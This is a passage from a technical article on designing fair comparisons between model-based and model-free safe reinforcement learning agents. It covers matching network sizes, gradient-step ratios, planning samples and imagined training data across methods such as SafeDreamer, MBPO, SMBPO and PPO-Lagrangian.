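| MBPPO-Lagrangian | 8,194 | 16,258 | 1,258,560 | 1,283,012 |
| SafeDreamer | At least 2.2 million | At least 4.5 million | At least 4.5 million | At least 11.2 million |

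To match MBPPO-Lagrangian's total parameter count, PPO-Lagrangian would need two hidden layers of about 623 units each in its policy and critics. But its policy, the network that chooses the actions, would then have about 428,000 parameters, 52 times as many as MBPPO-Lagrangian's policy.

Equal policy networks are the better match for Jayant and Bhatnagar's purpose, because MBPPO-Lagrangian is essentially PPO-Lagrangian trained on imagined data. PPO-Lagrangian might still have done better with larger networks, which is worth testing, but evidence from other tasks suggests that simply widening them might not help.

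### Larger networks in PPO

*Policy as Data* (2026) introduces an algorithm whose networks have two layers of 128 units, while PPO's default is two layers of 64. To test whether size explained the new algorithm's advantage, the researchers also trained PPO with 128 units on eight simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task. They first left PPO's other settings alone, then lowered its learning rate.

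| Task | PPO, 64 units | PPO, 128 units | PPO, 128 units, lower learning rate | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,855 | 1,260 | 1,537 | 2,831 |
| Hopper | 2,588 | 2,154 | 2,363 | 2,607 |
| Humanoid | 1,100 | 1,187 | 1,573 | 3,768 |
| Walker2d | 3,450 | 3,262 | 3,812 | 3,546 |

The wider network did worse on four of the eight tasks, better on three and the same on one. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The drop on Ant is nearly three standard errors, but the drop on Hopper is little more than one. Lowering the learning rate improved the wider network on six of the eight tasks.

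Much of the benefit of a larger network can depend on other settings, as PPO's results on Humanoid show. Widening the network raised PPO's score by only 87 points, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that size hardly mattered. Lowering the learning rate added another 386 points. When the researchers also changed settings such as the limit on gradient size, PPO reached 2,370, more than twice its original score.

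Other studies also find that increasing network size eventually stops helping. *RN-D* (2026) varied the width of a PPO policy from 64 to 512 units and left the critic unchanged. The policy chooses among discrete bins for each action instead of using the usual normal distribution. Wider policies generally learned faster, and the largest gain on a humanoid task came from increasing the width from 64 to 128 or 256 units. At 512 units, the final return was sometimes no higher or slightly lower.

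### Larger networks in off-policy agents

SAC performs worse when its networks are enlarged if they are plain stacks of fully connected layers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, increased SAC's policy and critics from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters on three humanoid tasks. Performance fell as the plain networks grew, but rose as networks with an architecture called SimBa grew.

SimBa rescales each input using a running mean and variance, adds connections that carry a block's input past its layers unchanged, and normalizes the signals inside the network. On a set of difficult humanoid and dog tasks, adding only the connections to a plain network raised its average return by about 50 points, and only normalizing the signals raised it by about 150. Using all the components together raised it by about 550.

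Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, found something similar with BRO, an agent based on SAC. They tried critics from 0.55 million to 26 million parameters, and most of the gain came by about 5 million. On four tasks with a simulated dog, BRO had an average return of 763.5 with its own critic architecture and 167 with a plain one. But standard SAC performed weakly with that architecture and none of BRO's other changes.

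A well-designed large critic can change whether a model-free agent beats a model-based one. The planning agent TD-MPC2 needed about 2.5 times as many environment steps as BRO to reach the same performance on seven difficult dog and humanoid tasks. A comparison with ordinary SAC would have made planning look much better. Removing the larger critic was among the changes that hurt BRO most, though its success also comes from exploring differently and taking ten gradient steps per environment step.

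Two of the studies also suggest that extra parameters help more in the critic than in the policy. Lee and colleagues found that a larger critic generally helped while a larger policy tended to hurt, and Nauman and colleagues saw no benefit from a larger policy. Huang and colleagues enlarged both. *FlashSAC* also scales both in its width test, so that test can't separate their effects.

Two networks with the same number of parameters can also differ greatly in performance. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) tested agents that learn to reach goals without a hand-designed reward. In all three environments, networks with eight layers of 256 units outperformed the widest four-layer networks, which had up to 2,048 units per layer and many more parameters. For SAC's critic, however, Lee and colleagues found that adding width was generally more effective than adding depth. Researchers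 who match parameter counts therefore still have to choose a width and depth, and the best choice depends on the agent.

It is also unfair to modernize only one agent's architecture. When Lee and colleagues replaced TD-MPC2's encoder with SimBa and kept the number of parameters the same, its average return rose by 170 points. If the model-based agent has normalized layers and the model-free agent doesn't, some of the model-based agent's advantage may come from that difference rather than from its world model.

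### Why widening without retuning can backfire

The same learning rate can change a wider network's output more. An optimizer such as Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every gradient step. A unit in a wider network sums more inputs, so its output moves further if the weight changes push it in the same direction. Widening the layers from 64 to 512 units could make this movement up to eight times as large.

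For PPO, this can push the policy too far from the one that collected the data. Clipping doesn't fully prevent this, because it can't pull back a policy that has already moved too far. A lower learning rate reduces the overshoot, which fits the partial recovery in *Policy as Data*.

Adding layers can also make a network harder to train. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that PPO and three other algorithms got worse as their networks became deeper and wider. In two of them, DQN and Rainbow, which learn the value of each possible action, the gradients shrank to almost zero as depth increased, and a network with gradients that small barely learns, however many parameters it has.

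In SAC, errors can also compound, because if the critic overestimates a value, the targets it learns from next rise too. In Nauman and colleagues' experiments on dog tasks, the plain critic's average prediction reached about 120,000, compared with 58 for their own architecture.

In a safe agent, the cost critic could fail in the same way. If it overestimated future costs, the policy would give up reward unnecessarily. If it underestimated them, the policy would take risks until the multiplier λ rose enough to compensate. Either failure would make a model-free baseline look worse, and a reader might wrongly blame the lack of a world model.

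### How much of this applies to safe agents?

The evidence on large networks comes almost entirely from tasks without a cost limit. Neither BRO nor SimBa was designed for constrained tasks, and both were tested on benchmarks that measure only return or success. The same is true of SimBa's successor, SimbaV2 (*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Costs may also be harder to predict than rewards. Huang and colleagues note that costs are sparse and unevenly distributed, which makes the cost critic difficult to train.

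*Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer, with a robot arm that has to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. With relative position control, three layers of 256 units were enough for both the policy and the value network. Four layers of 256, three of 512, and first layers of up to 2,048 units brought no benefit, while two-layer networks took longer to converge. With absolute position control, four layers of 256 did slightly better than three. These results suggest that the usual two layers of 64 can be too small for a harder task, but not that a 100-fold increase would help.

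Huang and colleagues found that the cost of SafeDreamer, a model-based agent, fell further on SafetyPointGoal2 when its world model had a larger summary of each observation. Shrinking the world model to match a small baseline could therefore make the agent less safe, just as enlarging the baseline could make the baseline less stable.

A fair comparison should include the model-free agent at its standard size and at one or more larger sizes, with the learning rate retuned for each. At least one larger version should put most of its extra parameters in the critics and use normalized layers. If the model-based agent beats all of them, network size is unlikely to explain its advantage. These extra runs are practical for PPO-Lagrangian, which trains in minutes at its standard size.

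### Keeping the model's loss without planning

A world model can supply imagined transitions for training or search, and learning to predict can teach the agent a useful summary of its observations. SafeDreamer's world model provides both benefits, so comparing SafeDreamer with PPO-Lagrangian can't show which one matters.

A representation-only control separates the effect of the world model's representation from the effect of using the model to imagine transitions or search. The control trains the same world model with the same loss and gives the model's summary to the policy and critics, but it does no imagining or searching, so the policy and critics learn only from real data. Both agents have exactly the same networks, so they match in both policy size and total size, which is impossible when one agent has no world model.

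Safe SLAC is a published agent of this kind. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, designed it for tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. It works as follows:

1. The agent stores sequences of images, actions, rewards and costs from the environment.
2. A model learns to summarize the sequence so far and to predict the next image, reward and cost. Its loss also penalizes differences between the summary it predicts for the next step and the one it infers after seeing the next image.
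3. A reward critic and a cost critic take the summary as input and learn from the real rewards and costs.
4. The policy also takes the summary as input, and otherwise learns as in SAC-Lagrangian.

Huang and colleagues classify Safe SLAC as model-based, although their table of methods shows that it plans neither in the background nor at decision time. It could reasonably be called model-based or model-free, because it learns to predict the environment but trains its policy like a model-free agent. In a comparison, describing how the agent uses its predictions is more useful than arguing over the label.

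Safe SLAC's results suggest that the summary is valuable on its own. Huang and colleagues report that Safe SLAC performs about as well on image-based tasks as LAMBDA, which does train on imagined data. SafeDreamer reached lower costs than either, which could mean that planning is important for getting costs close to zero. But the three agents have different architectures and learners, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of planning.

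SafeDreamer's ablations don't isolate it either. When Huang and colleagues removed the loss for reconstructing observations, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall. The loss clearly matters, but removing it makes both the summary worse and the imagined costs less accurate.

Outside safe reinforcement learning, MR.Q also learns its features by predicting what happens next, as Safe SLAC does, and doesn't plan. It outperformed the model-based agent Newt in the comparison described earlier, which is another reason to test whether a safe agent's advantage comes from planning or just from better features.

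To test this in SafeDreamer, a researcher could keep all of its networks and losses, train the policy and critics on summaries of real sequences, and let the policy act without search. This control should take as many gradient steps as the original, on batches of the same size. If it matched SafeDreamer's reward and cost, the benefit would come from the representation and the extra parameters. If SafeDreamer did better, the difference would come from imagined data or search.

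## Matching the number of gradient steps

A model-based agent can take many gradient steps for each environment step because imagined data gives it more to learn from. To tell whether the extra steps explain its advantage over a model-free agent, a researcher has to compare the two agents' update-to-data ratios, which are the number of gradient steps each takes per environment step. Papers often omit these ratios, but readers can usually work out at least some of them from the reported settings.

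### Computing the ratio from a paper's settings

The basic calculation is:

update-to-data ratio = gradient steps ÷ environment steps

The world model, the policy and the critics can train at different rates, so each needs its own ratio of gradient steps to environment steps. Thomas and colleagues update SMBPO's world model 2,000 times every 250 environment steps, a ratio of 8. For the policy and critics, their paper gives only a symbol, n_actor, and no value, so anyone matching SMBPO's policy updates has to find the number in its code.

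SMBPO builds on Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which also trains SAC on short imagined rollouts but is designed for tasks without a safety constraint. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) reports that MBPO's policy takes 20 to 40 gradient steps per environment step, whereas SAC usually takes one.

SafeDreamer's settings include a "train ratio" of 512, which is the number of stored time steps it trains on for each new step it collects. Each gradient step uses 64 sequences of 16 time steps, or 1,024 time steps, so the agent takes 512 ÷ 1,024 = 0.5 gradient steps per new step. But SafeDreamer repeats each action for four environment steps, so the ratio is 0.5 per environment step if the code counts all four as new steps, and 0.125 if it counts one per decision. Over 2 million environment steps, the agent would take 1 million gradient steps in the first case and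 250,000 in the second, so it is worth checking the code before setting a baseline's ratio.

For PPO-Lagrangian, the ratio depends on how often the agent goes over each batch of experience. Suppose it collects D environment steps, then makes P passes over them in batches of B examples. It takes P × D ÷ B gradient steps, so:

update-to-data ratio = P ÷ B

The ratio of gradient steps to environment steps doesn't depend on how much data each cycle collects, so OmniSafe's default of 20,000 steps per cycle gives the same ratio as 2,000 would. With batches of 64, which the SafeDreamer experiments used for PPO-Lagrangian, 40 passes would give a ratio of 0.625 and one pass would give about 0.016. These are upper limits because OmniSafe can be set to stop a cycle's updates early once the policy has changed too much, so the actual number has to come from a training log.

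It is also easy to give PPO-Lagrangian too few gradient steps by accident. One of the sample configurations in OmniSafe's guide collects 2,048 steps per cycle and makes one pass over them. With batches of 64, the agent would take just 16,000 gradient steps in a run of about a million environment steps. The sample shows how to change the settings and would make a poor baseline.

### Why equal counts can mean unequal work

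Two agents can take the same number of gradient steps and learn from very different amounts of data. Multiplying the ratio by the batch size gives the number of training examples per environment step:

| Agent | Networks | Gradient steps per environment step | Examples per gradient step | Examples per environment step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian with 40 passes | Policy and critics | 0.625 | 64 | 40 |
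| SAC, usual setting | Policy and critics | 1 | 256 | 256 |
| SafeDreamer | World model | 0.125 or 0.5 | 1,024 | 128 or 512 |
| SMBPO | World model | 8 | 256 | 2,048 |
| MBPO | Policy and critics | 20 to 40 | 256 | 5,120 to 10,240 |

SafeDreamer takes fewer gradient steps than PPO-Lagrangian, but its world model trains on at least three times as many examples. Halving PPO-Lagrangian's batch size would also double its number of gradient steps without giving it any more data to process.

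The networks and losses differ too. For each policy update, SafeDreamer starts a 15-step imagined rollout from each of the 1,024 stored time steps, so it trains a policy of at least 2.2 million parameters on 15,360 imagined states. SMBPO trains its policy on 256 states per update. That policy has two layers of 256 units, or about 82,000 parameters for the example robot with 60 sensor readings and 2 actions. By the formula for training computation, one policy update takes at least 1,600 times as much computation in SafeDreamer as in SMBPO, not counting the rollouts.

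Matching gradient steps is therefore most informative in a no-model control, where it gives the policy and critics the same amount of training. An equal count means very little between agents as different as SafeDreamer and PPO-Lagrangian, for which it is better to match total training computation.

Even a no-model control can't match both the number of gradient steps and the number of real examples used in training. One version of MBPO takes 20 gradient steps per environment step, using batches of 256 examples, 95% of them imagined. The policy and critics therefore train on 20 × 256 = 5,120 examples per environment step, but only 256 of these are real. Ordinary SAC also trains on 256 real examples per environment step. If SAC takes 20 gradient steps to match MBPO, it trains on 5,120 real examples and reuses its data 20 times as much.

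SAC with 1 gradient step per environment step matches MBPO's reuse of real data, and SAC with 20 matches its number of gradient steps. It makes sense to run both. If a model-based agent beats only the 1-step version, its advantage may come from extra gradient steps. If it beats only the 20-step version, SAC may have overfitted to its stored data.

### The no-model control in MBPO

In Janner and colleagues' main results on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 environment steps as SAC did after 3 million. But to reach that performance, MBPO's policy would have taken at least 6 million gradient steps, and SAC's about 3 million at its usual ratio of one per environment step.

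To check whether the number of gradient steps explained the difference, Janner and colleagues ran SAC without imagined data on Hopper, a task in which a one-legged robot hops forward. They used the same range of ratios of gradient steps to environment steps as for MBPO. More gradient steps made SAC learn slightly faster, but it still needed many more environment steps than MBPO. Janner and colleagues argue that MBPO can take so many gradient steps because imagined data reduces the risk of overfitting.

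This is good evidence that the world model helped on Hopper. The evidence is weaker for the other tasks, including Ant, where the saving was so large, because the control was run only on Hopper. The control also tested only SAC's standard critics, which weren't designed for such a high ratio.

Later model-free agents changed the critics and did much better. REDQ and DroQ extend SAC to about 20 gradient steps per environment step. REDQ trains ten critics and computes each target from the lower estimate of two critics chosen at random, which limits overestimation. It learned about as fast as MBPO on the usual benchmark tasks, without a world model. DroQ gets similar results with less computation by using only two critics, with normalized layers and dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. BRO also uses normalized critics and takes many gradient steps per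 environment step.

A no-model control can therefore fail because its critics become unstable at that ratio, and the difference in performance is then wrongly credited to the world model. To prevent this, both agents need critics that stay stable at high ratios.

### The same comparison on another benchmark

MBPO's advantage also depends on the benchmark. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, compared MBPO with SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the suite Janner and colleagues had used, and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both suites use the same physics engine and have simulated robots that walk, run and hop. Each agent had six runs per task.

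MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. On the DeepMind Control tasks, it often learned more slowly than SAC, and on six of them it never did better than a random policy. ALM, another background planner, showed the same pattern, although it uses a different learner and trains its policy on imagined summaries of the observations. ALM failed on those six DeepMind Control tasks but learned well when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the imagined data.

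The paper isn't entirely clear about how many gradient steps SAC took. Its table of settings gives SAC and MBPO the same 20 per environment step, and the text repeatedly describes their settings as identical, but one passage gives SAC only one. If the table is right, SAC was a proper control without a model on all 21 tasks. If SAC took only one, some of MBPO's gain in Gym could have come from its extra gradient steps, and some of its losses in DeepMind Control from taking too many per environment step.

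The follow-up tests on DeepMind Control tasks make the second explanation less likely:

| Change to MBPO | Result |
|---|---|
| Vary the share of imagined data in each batch | More imagined data lowered returns on both tasks tested, and on one of them even a small share did severe damage |
| Replace the world model with the simulator itself | MBPO could learn, but on four of six tasks it didn't consistently learn faster than SAC |
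| Reset the policy and critics every 20,000 environment steps | MBPO improved on three tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better on most tasks |
| Try 174 other combinations of settings in 441 runs | No combination gave consistently good performance |

The first test matters most because it changes the data but not the number of gradient steps. MBPO did worse as its batches contained more imagined data, so the imagined data itself must have been harmful. The world model's error also stayed above 25% of the size of the true values on the six failing tasks, and above 100% on the two with a hopping robot, compared with well below 25% in Gym. With a high ratio, the agent trains on these errors many times before it collects more real data.

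Even when a simulator gave MBPO perfect one-step predictions, it had no consistent advantage over SAC. Resetting the networks, which restores some of their ability to learn, helped SAC at least as much as it helped MBPO. A researcher who added resets only to the model-based agent would have seen a large improvement on two tasks with a four-legged robot and might have attributed it to the world model.

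### How much of the failure was fixable

In a second paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced much of the failure to two details of MBPO's world model. The model learns to predict the reward and the next state with a single loss. In the DeepMind Control Suite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, a different scale from the state readings. The loss therefore gave too little weight to the reward, and the model predicted rewards near zero even where the real ones were clearly positive. Most of the critics' training data came from this model, so they learned to assign low values to all of the agent's actions.

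The other problem was that MBPO's model predicts the change from one state to the next, which is common practice. On the failing tasks, predicting the change led to much more uncertain predictions than predicting the next state directly.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled the reward and state targets separately and made the model predict the next state directly. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks it had previously failed and kept its strong results in Gym. Neither change was enough alone. The modified MBPO still failed on two tasks with the hopping robot. Removing a touch sensor, whose readings jump abruptly, let it match SAC on one of them.

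So the original comparison showed only that MBPO's imagined data was harmful on those tasks. DreamerV3 also trains its policy on imagined data, and it does very well in the DeepMind Control Suite. A no-model control tests one world model on one set of tasks, and a result in either direction may depend on details as small as the scaling of a prediction target.

This problem is a particular concern for safe agents. SMBPO's world model is also trained to predict the next state and reward with a single loss, and Thomas and colleagues tested it on modified versions of four Gym tasks, so its results come from the suite where MBPO does well. A world model that predicts cost alongside dozens of sensor readings could have the same scaling problem. MBPO's agent failed to learn when its model predicted rewards near zero, but a safe agent whose model predicted costs near zero might learn quickly and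 treat dangerous actions as safe. Before running a long comparison, it is worth checking the model's predicted costs against real ones, especially for the few transitions with a cost above zero.

### Why PPO and CPO can't use the extra gradient steps

Most published comparisons in safe reinforcement learning use PPO-Lagrangian or CPO as baselines, and neither can simply take 20 gradient steps per environment step. To reach that rate with minibatches of 64 samples, PPO-Lagrangian would need 20 × 64 = 1,280 passes over each batch of experience.

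PPO's clipping would waste most of those passes. Once an action's probability moves past the clipping limit in the direction its advantage favors, that action stops contributing to the update. Further passes then either change the policy little or, through the actions that still contribute, push it away from the policy that collected the data. If early stopping is on, most of those passes won't run.

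CPO has an even stricter limit of one policy update per cycle. It chooses the best change it can find within a trust region, a small neighborhood around the policy that collected the data. With OmniSafe's default of 20,000 environment steps per cycle, a run of 10 million steps contains only 500 policy updates. Repeating the update on the same data would defeat the purpose of the trust region, because the policy could leave it over several updates. CPO's critics can take more gradient steps, but they would only become better at predicting the returns of a policy that is about to change.

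Imagined data removes this limit because MBPPO-Lagrangian's world model can generate fresh experience from the current policy after every update. The agent can therefore take many more useful gradient steps per environment step than with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. These extra steps are part of the world model's benefit, so treating them only as an unfair advantage would be misleading.

But then PPO-Lagrangian can't show whether another use of the same real data would have worked as well. That requires an off-policy baseline, which can keep learning from old experience. OmniSafe includes Lagrangian versions of three off-policy algorithms, DDPG, SAC and TD3, so a researcher doesn't have to build one. For an agent like MBPPO-Lagrangian, two baselines are useful:

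- PPO-Lagrangian, with its number of passes tuned, shows what the same learner can do without a model.
- SAC-Lagrangian at a high ratio shows how far a model-free agent can get by reusing real data.

If MBPPO-Lagrangian beats only PPO-Lagrangian, the world model makes PPO more efficient, but a designer might do better to use SAC-Lagrangian without a model. The control for SMBPO is simpler because SMBPO's learner is already off-policy. That control is SAC with the same penalty for unsafe states, the same n_actor and batches of only real data.

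### What a high ratio does to a safe agent

Raising the ratio for an unconstrained agent mainly risks errors in its reward critics. A safe agent also has a cost critic, which tends to err by underestimating the cost of the actions the policy chooses, because the policy is trained to choose actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost. If the critic underestimates an action's cost by chance, training shifts the policy toward that action. At a high ratio, the policy takes many more gradient steps in that direction before the agent tries the action and the critic can be corrected with its real cost.

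SAC uses the lower of two reward estimates, but a cautious agent needs the higher of two cost estimates, because the lower one would make it more optimistic about safety. CAL, an off-policy safe agent introduced in 2024, trains several cost critics and adds to their average prediction a margin that grows with their disagreement. Its developers found that without this margin, off-policy Lagrangian agents could underestimate cost badly enough to break the cost limit.

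The multiplier λ can also lag behind the policy. If SAC-Lagrangian updates λ once per 1,000-step episode, the policy takes 1,000 gradient steps between updates of λ at a ratio of 1, and 20,000 at a ratio of 20. At the higher ratio, the policy adapts much more closely to each value of λ before that value changes, and if λ is too low, it has more gradient steps in which to become unsafe. A learning rate for λ that worked at a ratio of 1 may therefore be too low at 20.

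For these reasons, a high-ratio baseline could exceed the cost limit even if a well-designed model-free agent could stay under it. A fair test would run SAC-Lagrangian at a ratio of 1, at the model-based agent's ratio and at one or more ratios in between, with normalized critics, a cautious cost estimate and a separately tuned learning rate for λ. It should also log the cost critic's predictions alongside the actual costs. If the predictions fall well below the actual costs as the ratio rises, the baseline has failed because of its critic, and its result provides little evidence about the value of a world model.

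Most of these runs are feasible. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rewrote MBPO so that 36 runs of 500,000 environment steps took about four days on one GPU, or under three hours each. They estimated that the original code would have needed 104 days. SAC at the same ratio should take even less compute, since it has no world model to train. A single SMBPO run took Thomas and colleagues up to 72 hours.

### When the updates happen

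Two agents with the same ratio can still differ in when they take their gradient steps. One might take 20 after every environment step, while another collects 5,000 environment steps with a fixed policy and then takes 100,000 gradient steps.

Update schedules matter in practice because engineers may want to inspect a policy before it runs on a real machine and may not allow it to change while it is running. The machine may also lack the computing power to train the agent. ICLR Blogposts' *Fair Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Comparisons with Explicit and Consistent Update Frequency* lists different schedules among model-based agents. MBPO updates its policy after every environment step and its world model every 250 steps. PETS, which plans at decision time and has no policy to train, updates its model after each episode. BREMEN, designed for settings that allow only a few deployments,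 updates after 100,000 or 200,000 steps.

The post also reports an experiment that separates the timing of updates from their number. The experiment used MBPO on three Gym tasks and updated the agent every 1, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 environment steps, with at least ten runs per setting. The policy's update ratio stayed the same within each task, at 10 for HalfCheetah, 20 for Walker2d and 40 for Hopper.

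| Task | Every 1,000 steps | Every 5,000 steps | Every 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Similar to updating every step | Worse | Worse |
| Walker2d | Similar to updating every step | Worse | Not tested |
| Hopper | Worse | Worse | Not tested |

Less frequent updates generally lowered MBPO's final performance, even though the policy took as many gradient steps. One likely reason is that the agent collects data with an outdated policy and then has to change that policy a lot without any feedback from the environment.

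Other settings changed along with the timing. In the default setting the world model trained every 250 steps, while in the others it trained only when the policy did. Each round of model training continued until the model stopped improving on held-out data, so the total number of world-model gradient steps probably varied. The buffer for imagined data grew from 400,000 transitions to 2 million or 4 million as updates became less frequent, and ICLR Blogposts found that its size affected performance. On Walker2d, the configuration for updates every 5,000 steps also generated half as many imagined rollouts per environment step. The experiment still shows that a comparison can go wrong if it matches only the number of gradient steps, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of the effect of timing.

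Rare updates also delay a safe agent's response to danger. If a policy starts to exceed its cost limit just after an update, an agent that updates every 5,000 steps will run that policy for five full episodes, while PPO-Lagrangian, with 20,000 steps per cycle, will run it for 20.

The number of cycles in a run also limits how far PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier, λ, can rise. OmniSafe recommends 20,000 steps per cycle for runs of 10 million steps and 2,048 for runs of about 1 million. Both runs then contain about 500 cycles, and with the same batch size and number of passes, they have the same ratio of gradient steps to environment steps. But if a researcher shortens the run to 1 million steps to match a model-based agent and keeps the 20,000-step cycles, only 50 cycles remain. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.035, each cycle changes λ by roughly 0.035 at most, so λ could rise by only about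 1.75 in 50 cycles, compared with 17.5 in 500. PPO-Lagrangian might then finish over its cost limit because λ had too few updates.

If the aim is to find out which agent suits a machine that allows only occasional updates, both agents should follow the same update schedule. In other comparisons, each agent can use the schedule that works best for it, provided the researcher reports that schedule and adjusts it to the length of the run.

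## Matching planning samples and imagined data

A count of gradient steps doesn't include the steps an agent takes inside its world model. Decision-time planning uses these steps for as long as the agent is in use, while background planning uses them only during training, so they need to be counted separately for each. A model-free agent does neither kind of planning, so a researcher has to decide what to give it instead.

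### Counting the search before each action

For a planner that samples action sequences, the count is:

world-model steps per decision = planning samples × iterations × horizon

Planning samples are the candidate action sequences in one iteration, and the horizon is the number of actions in each sequence. SafeDreamer uses 500 samples, 6 iterations and a horizon of 15, so each round of planning takes 500 × 6 × 15 = 45,000 world-model steps. When the inputs are sensor readings, its policy suggests 25 extra sequences per iteration, which raises the total to 47,250. With an action repeat of 4, the 45,000 steps come to 11,250 per environment step.

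Two planners with the same total can search very differently. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a simple environment in which one of A actions leads towards the reward at every step and any other action ends the chance of reaching it. If a planner tries m random sequences of n actions in a perfect model, the probability that at least one of them works is:

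1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions to choose from, 1,000 random sequences of 3 actions have a 63% chance of including the right one. Using the same 3,000 world-model steps for 500 sequences of 6 actions lowers that chance to 0.05%. Real planners do much better than random search because they refine their sequences and often start from actions proposed by a policy. But Chang and colleagues argue that long horizons remain difficult for these planners, so a paper should report all three numbers and not only their product.

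The planning horizon also needs converting when methods repeat actions a different number of times. SafeDreamer's 15 planned actions cover 60 environment steps because each action is repeated four times. With the same horizon setting, a planner that chooses a new action at every step would cover only 15 steps.

The formula doesn't apply to every planner. MuZero, a DeepMind agent best known for playing board games and Atari, builds a tree of possible futures, and each simulation adds one predicted state to the tree. A search with 50 simulations therefore takes about 50 world-model steps, while SafeDreamer takes about 900 times as many. The two planners can at least be compared by world-model steps, but comparing MuZero's simulations with SafeDreamer's samples would be meaningless.

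### The planner with a perfect simulator

Huang and colleagues included a baseline that searches in the benchmark simulator instead of a learned world model. Searching in the simulator is slow, so they cut the number of samples to 150. With the same 6 iterations and horizon of 15, the baseline takes 13,500 steps per decision, 30% of SafeDreamer's total. It also has no critics to estimate what happens after the fifteenth action. Its result therefore isn't necessarily the best that any planner could achieve, even though its predictions are never wrong.

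If SafeDreamer beats this baseline, the result is weak evidence about the quality of its world model, because the baseline has a better model but a weaker search. The smaller number of samples could matter most when safe plans are rare. Suppose 1% of the first random sequences are safe. With 500 samples, the chance of finding at least one safe sequence is 99.3%, but with 150 it is 78%. The search can still move towards safer sequences in later iterations, but it has fewer iterations left to improve the reward.

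On SafetyPointButton1, where the obstacles move, the baseline struggled to stay safe. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a cost critic. That may be part of the reason, but SafeDreamer's simplest search variant also judges candidates without a cost critic, and it earned more reward on this task than the variant that plans in the background. Running SafeDreamer with 150 samples would show how much using fewer samples matters.

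The results also need a separate line for the simulator steps taken inside the search. With 250 decisions in a 1,000-step episode, this baseline would take about 3.4 million simulator steps per episode, more than the 2 million environment steps SafeDreamer used for its whole training run. The baseline is a useful reference point for search, but it is not evidence about which agent learns from less experience.

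### Counting imagined training data

For background planning, the count is:

imagined transitions per environment step = rollouts per environment step × rollout length

SMBPO uses 10-step rollouts, which Thomas and colleagues found worked slightly better than 5-step ones. They give the number of rollouts only as a symbol, but Janner and colleagues used 400 per environment step for MBPO. With that setting, SMBPO would generate 4,000 imagined transitions for every real one.

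An agent may not train on all the data it generates. SMBPO takes 10% of each batch of 256 from real data, so a batch contains about 26 real examples and 230 imagined ones. At 20 gradient steps per environment step, the agent would train on about 4,600 imagined examples, slightly more than the 4,000 it generates. At 10 gradient steps, it would train on about 2,300, and at least two-fifths of the imagined transitions would go unused. Doubling the number of rollouts would then double the computation needed to generate data without increasing the amount of training, although the data might be more varied.

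The real share, the fraction of each batch drawn from real data, is a separate setting. Raising it from 10% to 50% leaves the number of gradient steps unchanged but makes the agent reuse its real data five times as much. To match two background planners, a researcher therefore needs the number of gradient steps, the number and length of the rollouts, and the real share. Running one agent at several real shares, up to the 100% used in the no-model control, shows whether its imagined data helps.

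Each of SafeDreamer's policy updates uses 15,360 imagined transitions, so its two possible update-to-data ratios, 0.125 and 0.5, give 1,920 or 7,680 per environment step. The variants that search also train a policy in this way, and they pay for both uses of the model:

| Agent | World-model steps per environment step during training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer with search, camera images | 13,170 or 18,930, of which 11,250 are for search | 11,250 |
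| SafeDreamer with background planning | 1,920 or 7,680 | None for planning |
| SMBPO, assuming 400 rollouts | 4,000 | None |
| SAC-Lagrangian or PPO-Lagrangian | None | None |

These figures leave out the passes needed to fit the world model itself, and they don't account for differences in network size.

### What a model-free agent can do instead of planning

A model-free policy has no direct equivalent of planning samples. Running its network 45,000 times on the same observation would only produce 45,000 actions drawn from the same distribution, and choosing the best one would require some way of judging them.

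A SAC-Lagrangian agent could use its critics to choose among several actions sampled from its policy, rejecting those with a high predicted cost and taking the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. PPO-Lagrangian would need an additional network to do this, because its critics estimate values for states, not individual actions.

Two of the baselines in Thomas and colleagues' experiments already use versions of this idea. SQRL combines a Lagrangian penalty with a critic that rejects risky actions, and the model-free version of Recovery RL switches to a backup policy when its critic predicts danger. SMBPO achieved similar or better rewards than these agents with far fewer violations. This suggests that training on imagined data can help more than a filter, but SMBPO doesn't search before it acts, so we can't tell from this result whether search would beat the filter.

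Having the critics rank more actions can also make the agent worse. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every possible action instead of concentrating on those the policy prefers. On Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the agent then did substantially worse than its policy alone, even with perfect predictions from the simulator. The agent had rarely tried the actions its policy avoided, so its value estimates for them were less reliable, and the action with the highest estimate was often one whose value was greatly overestimated. A model-free agent that ranks hundreds of actions runs the same risk. It makes sense to try a few different numbers of candidate actions, such as 1, 8 and 64, with cautious critics, and use whichever works best.

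Another substitute is to build the extra computation into the policy network. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) describes a recurrent network with no built-in planning procedure but enough capacity to learn an approximate one. Running its recurrent layers several times before each action would give a model-free agent more computation per decision, although the network would have to learn how to use that computation.

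The most informative control is a policy-only run of the model-based agent. Most planning agents train a policy to suggest candidate actions, so a researcher can switch off the search and let that policy choose the actions. The networks and inputs stay the same, as in the representation-only control.

### Switching off search before or after training

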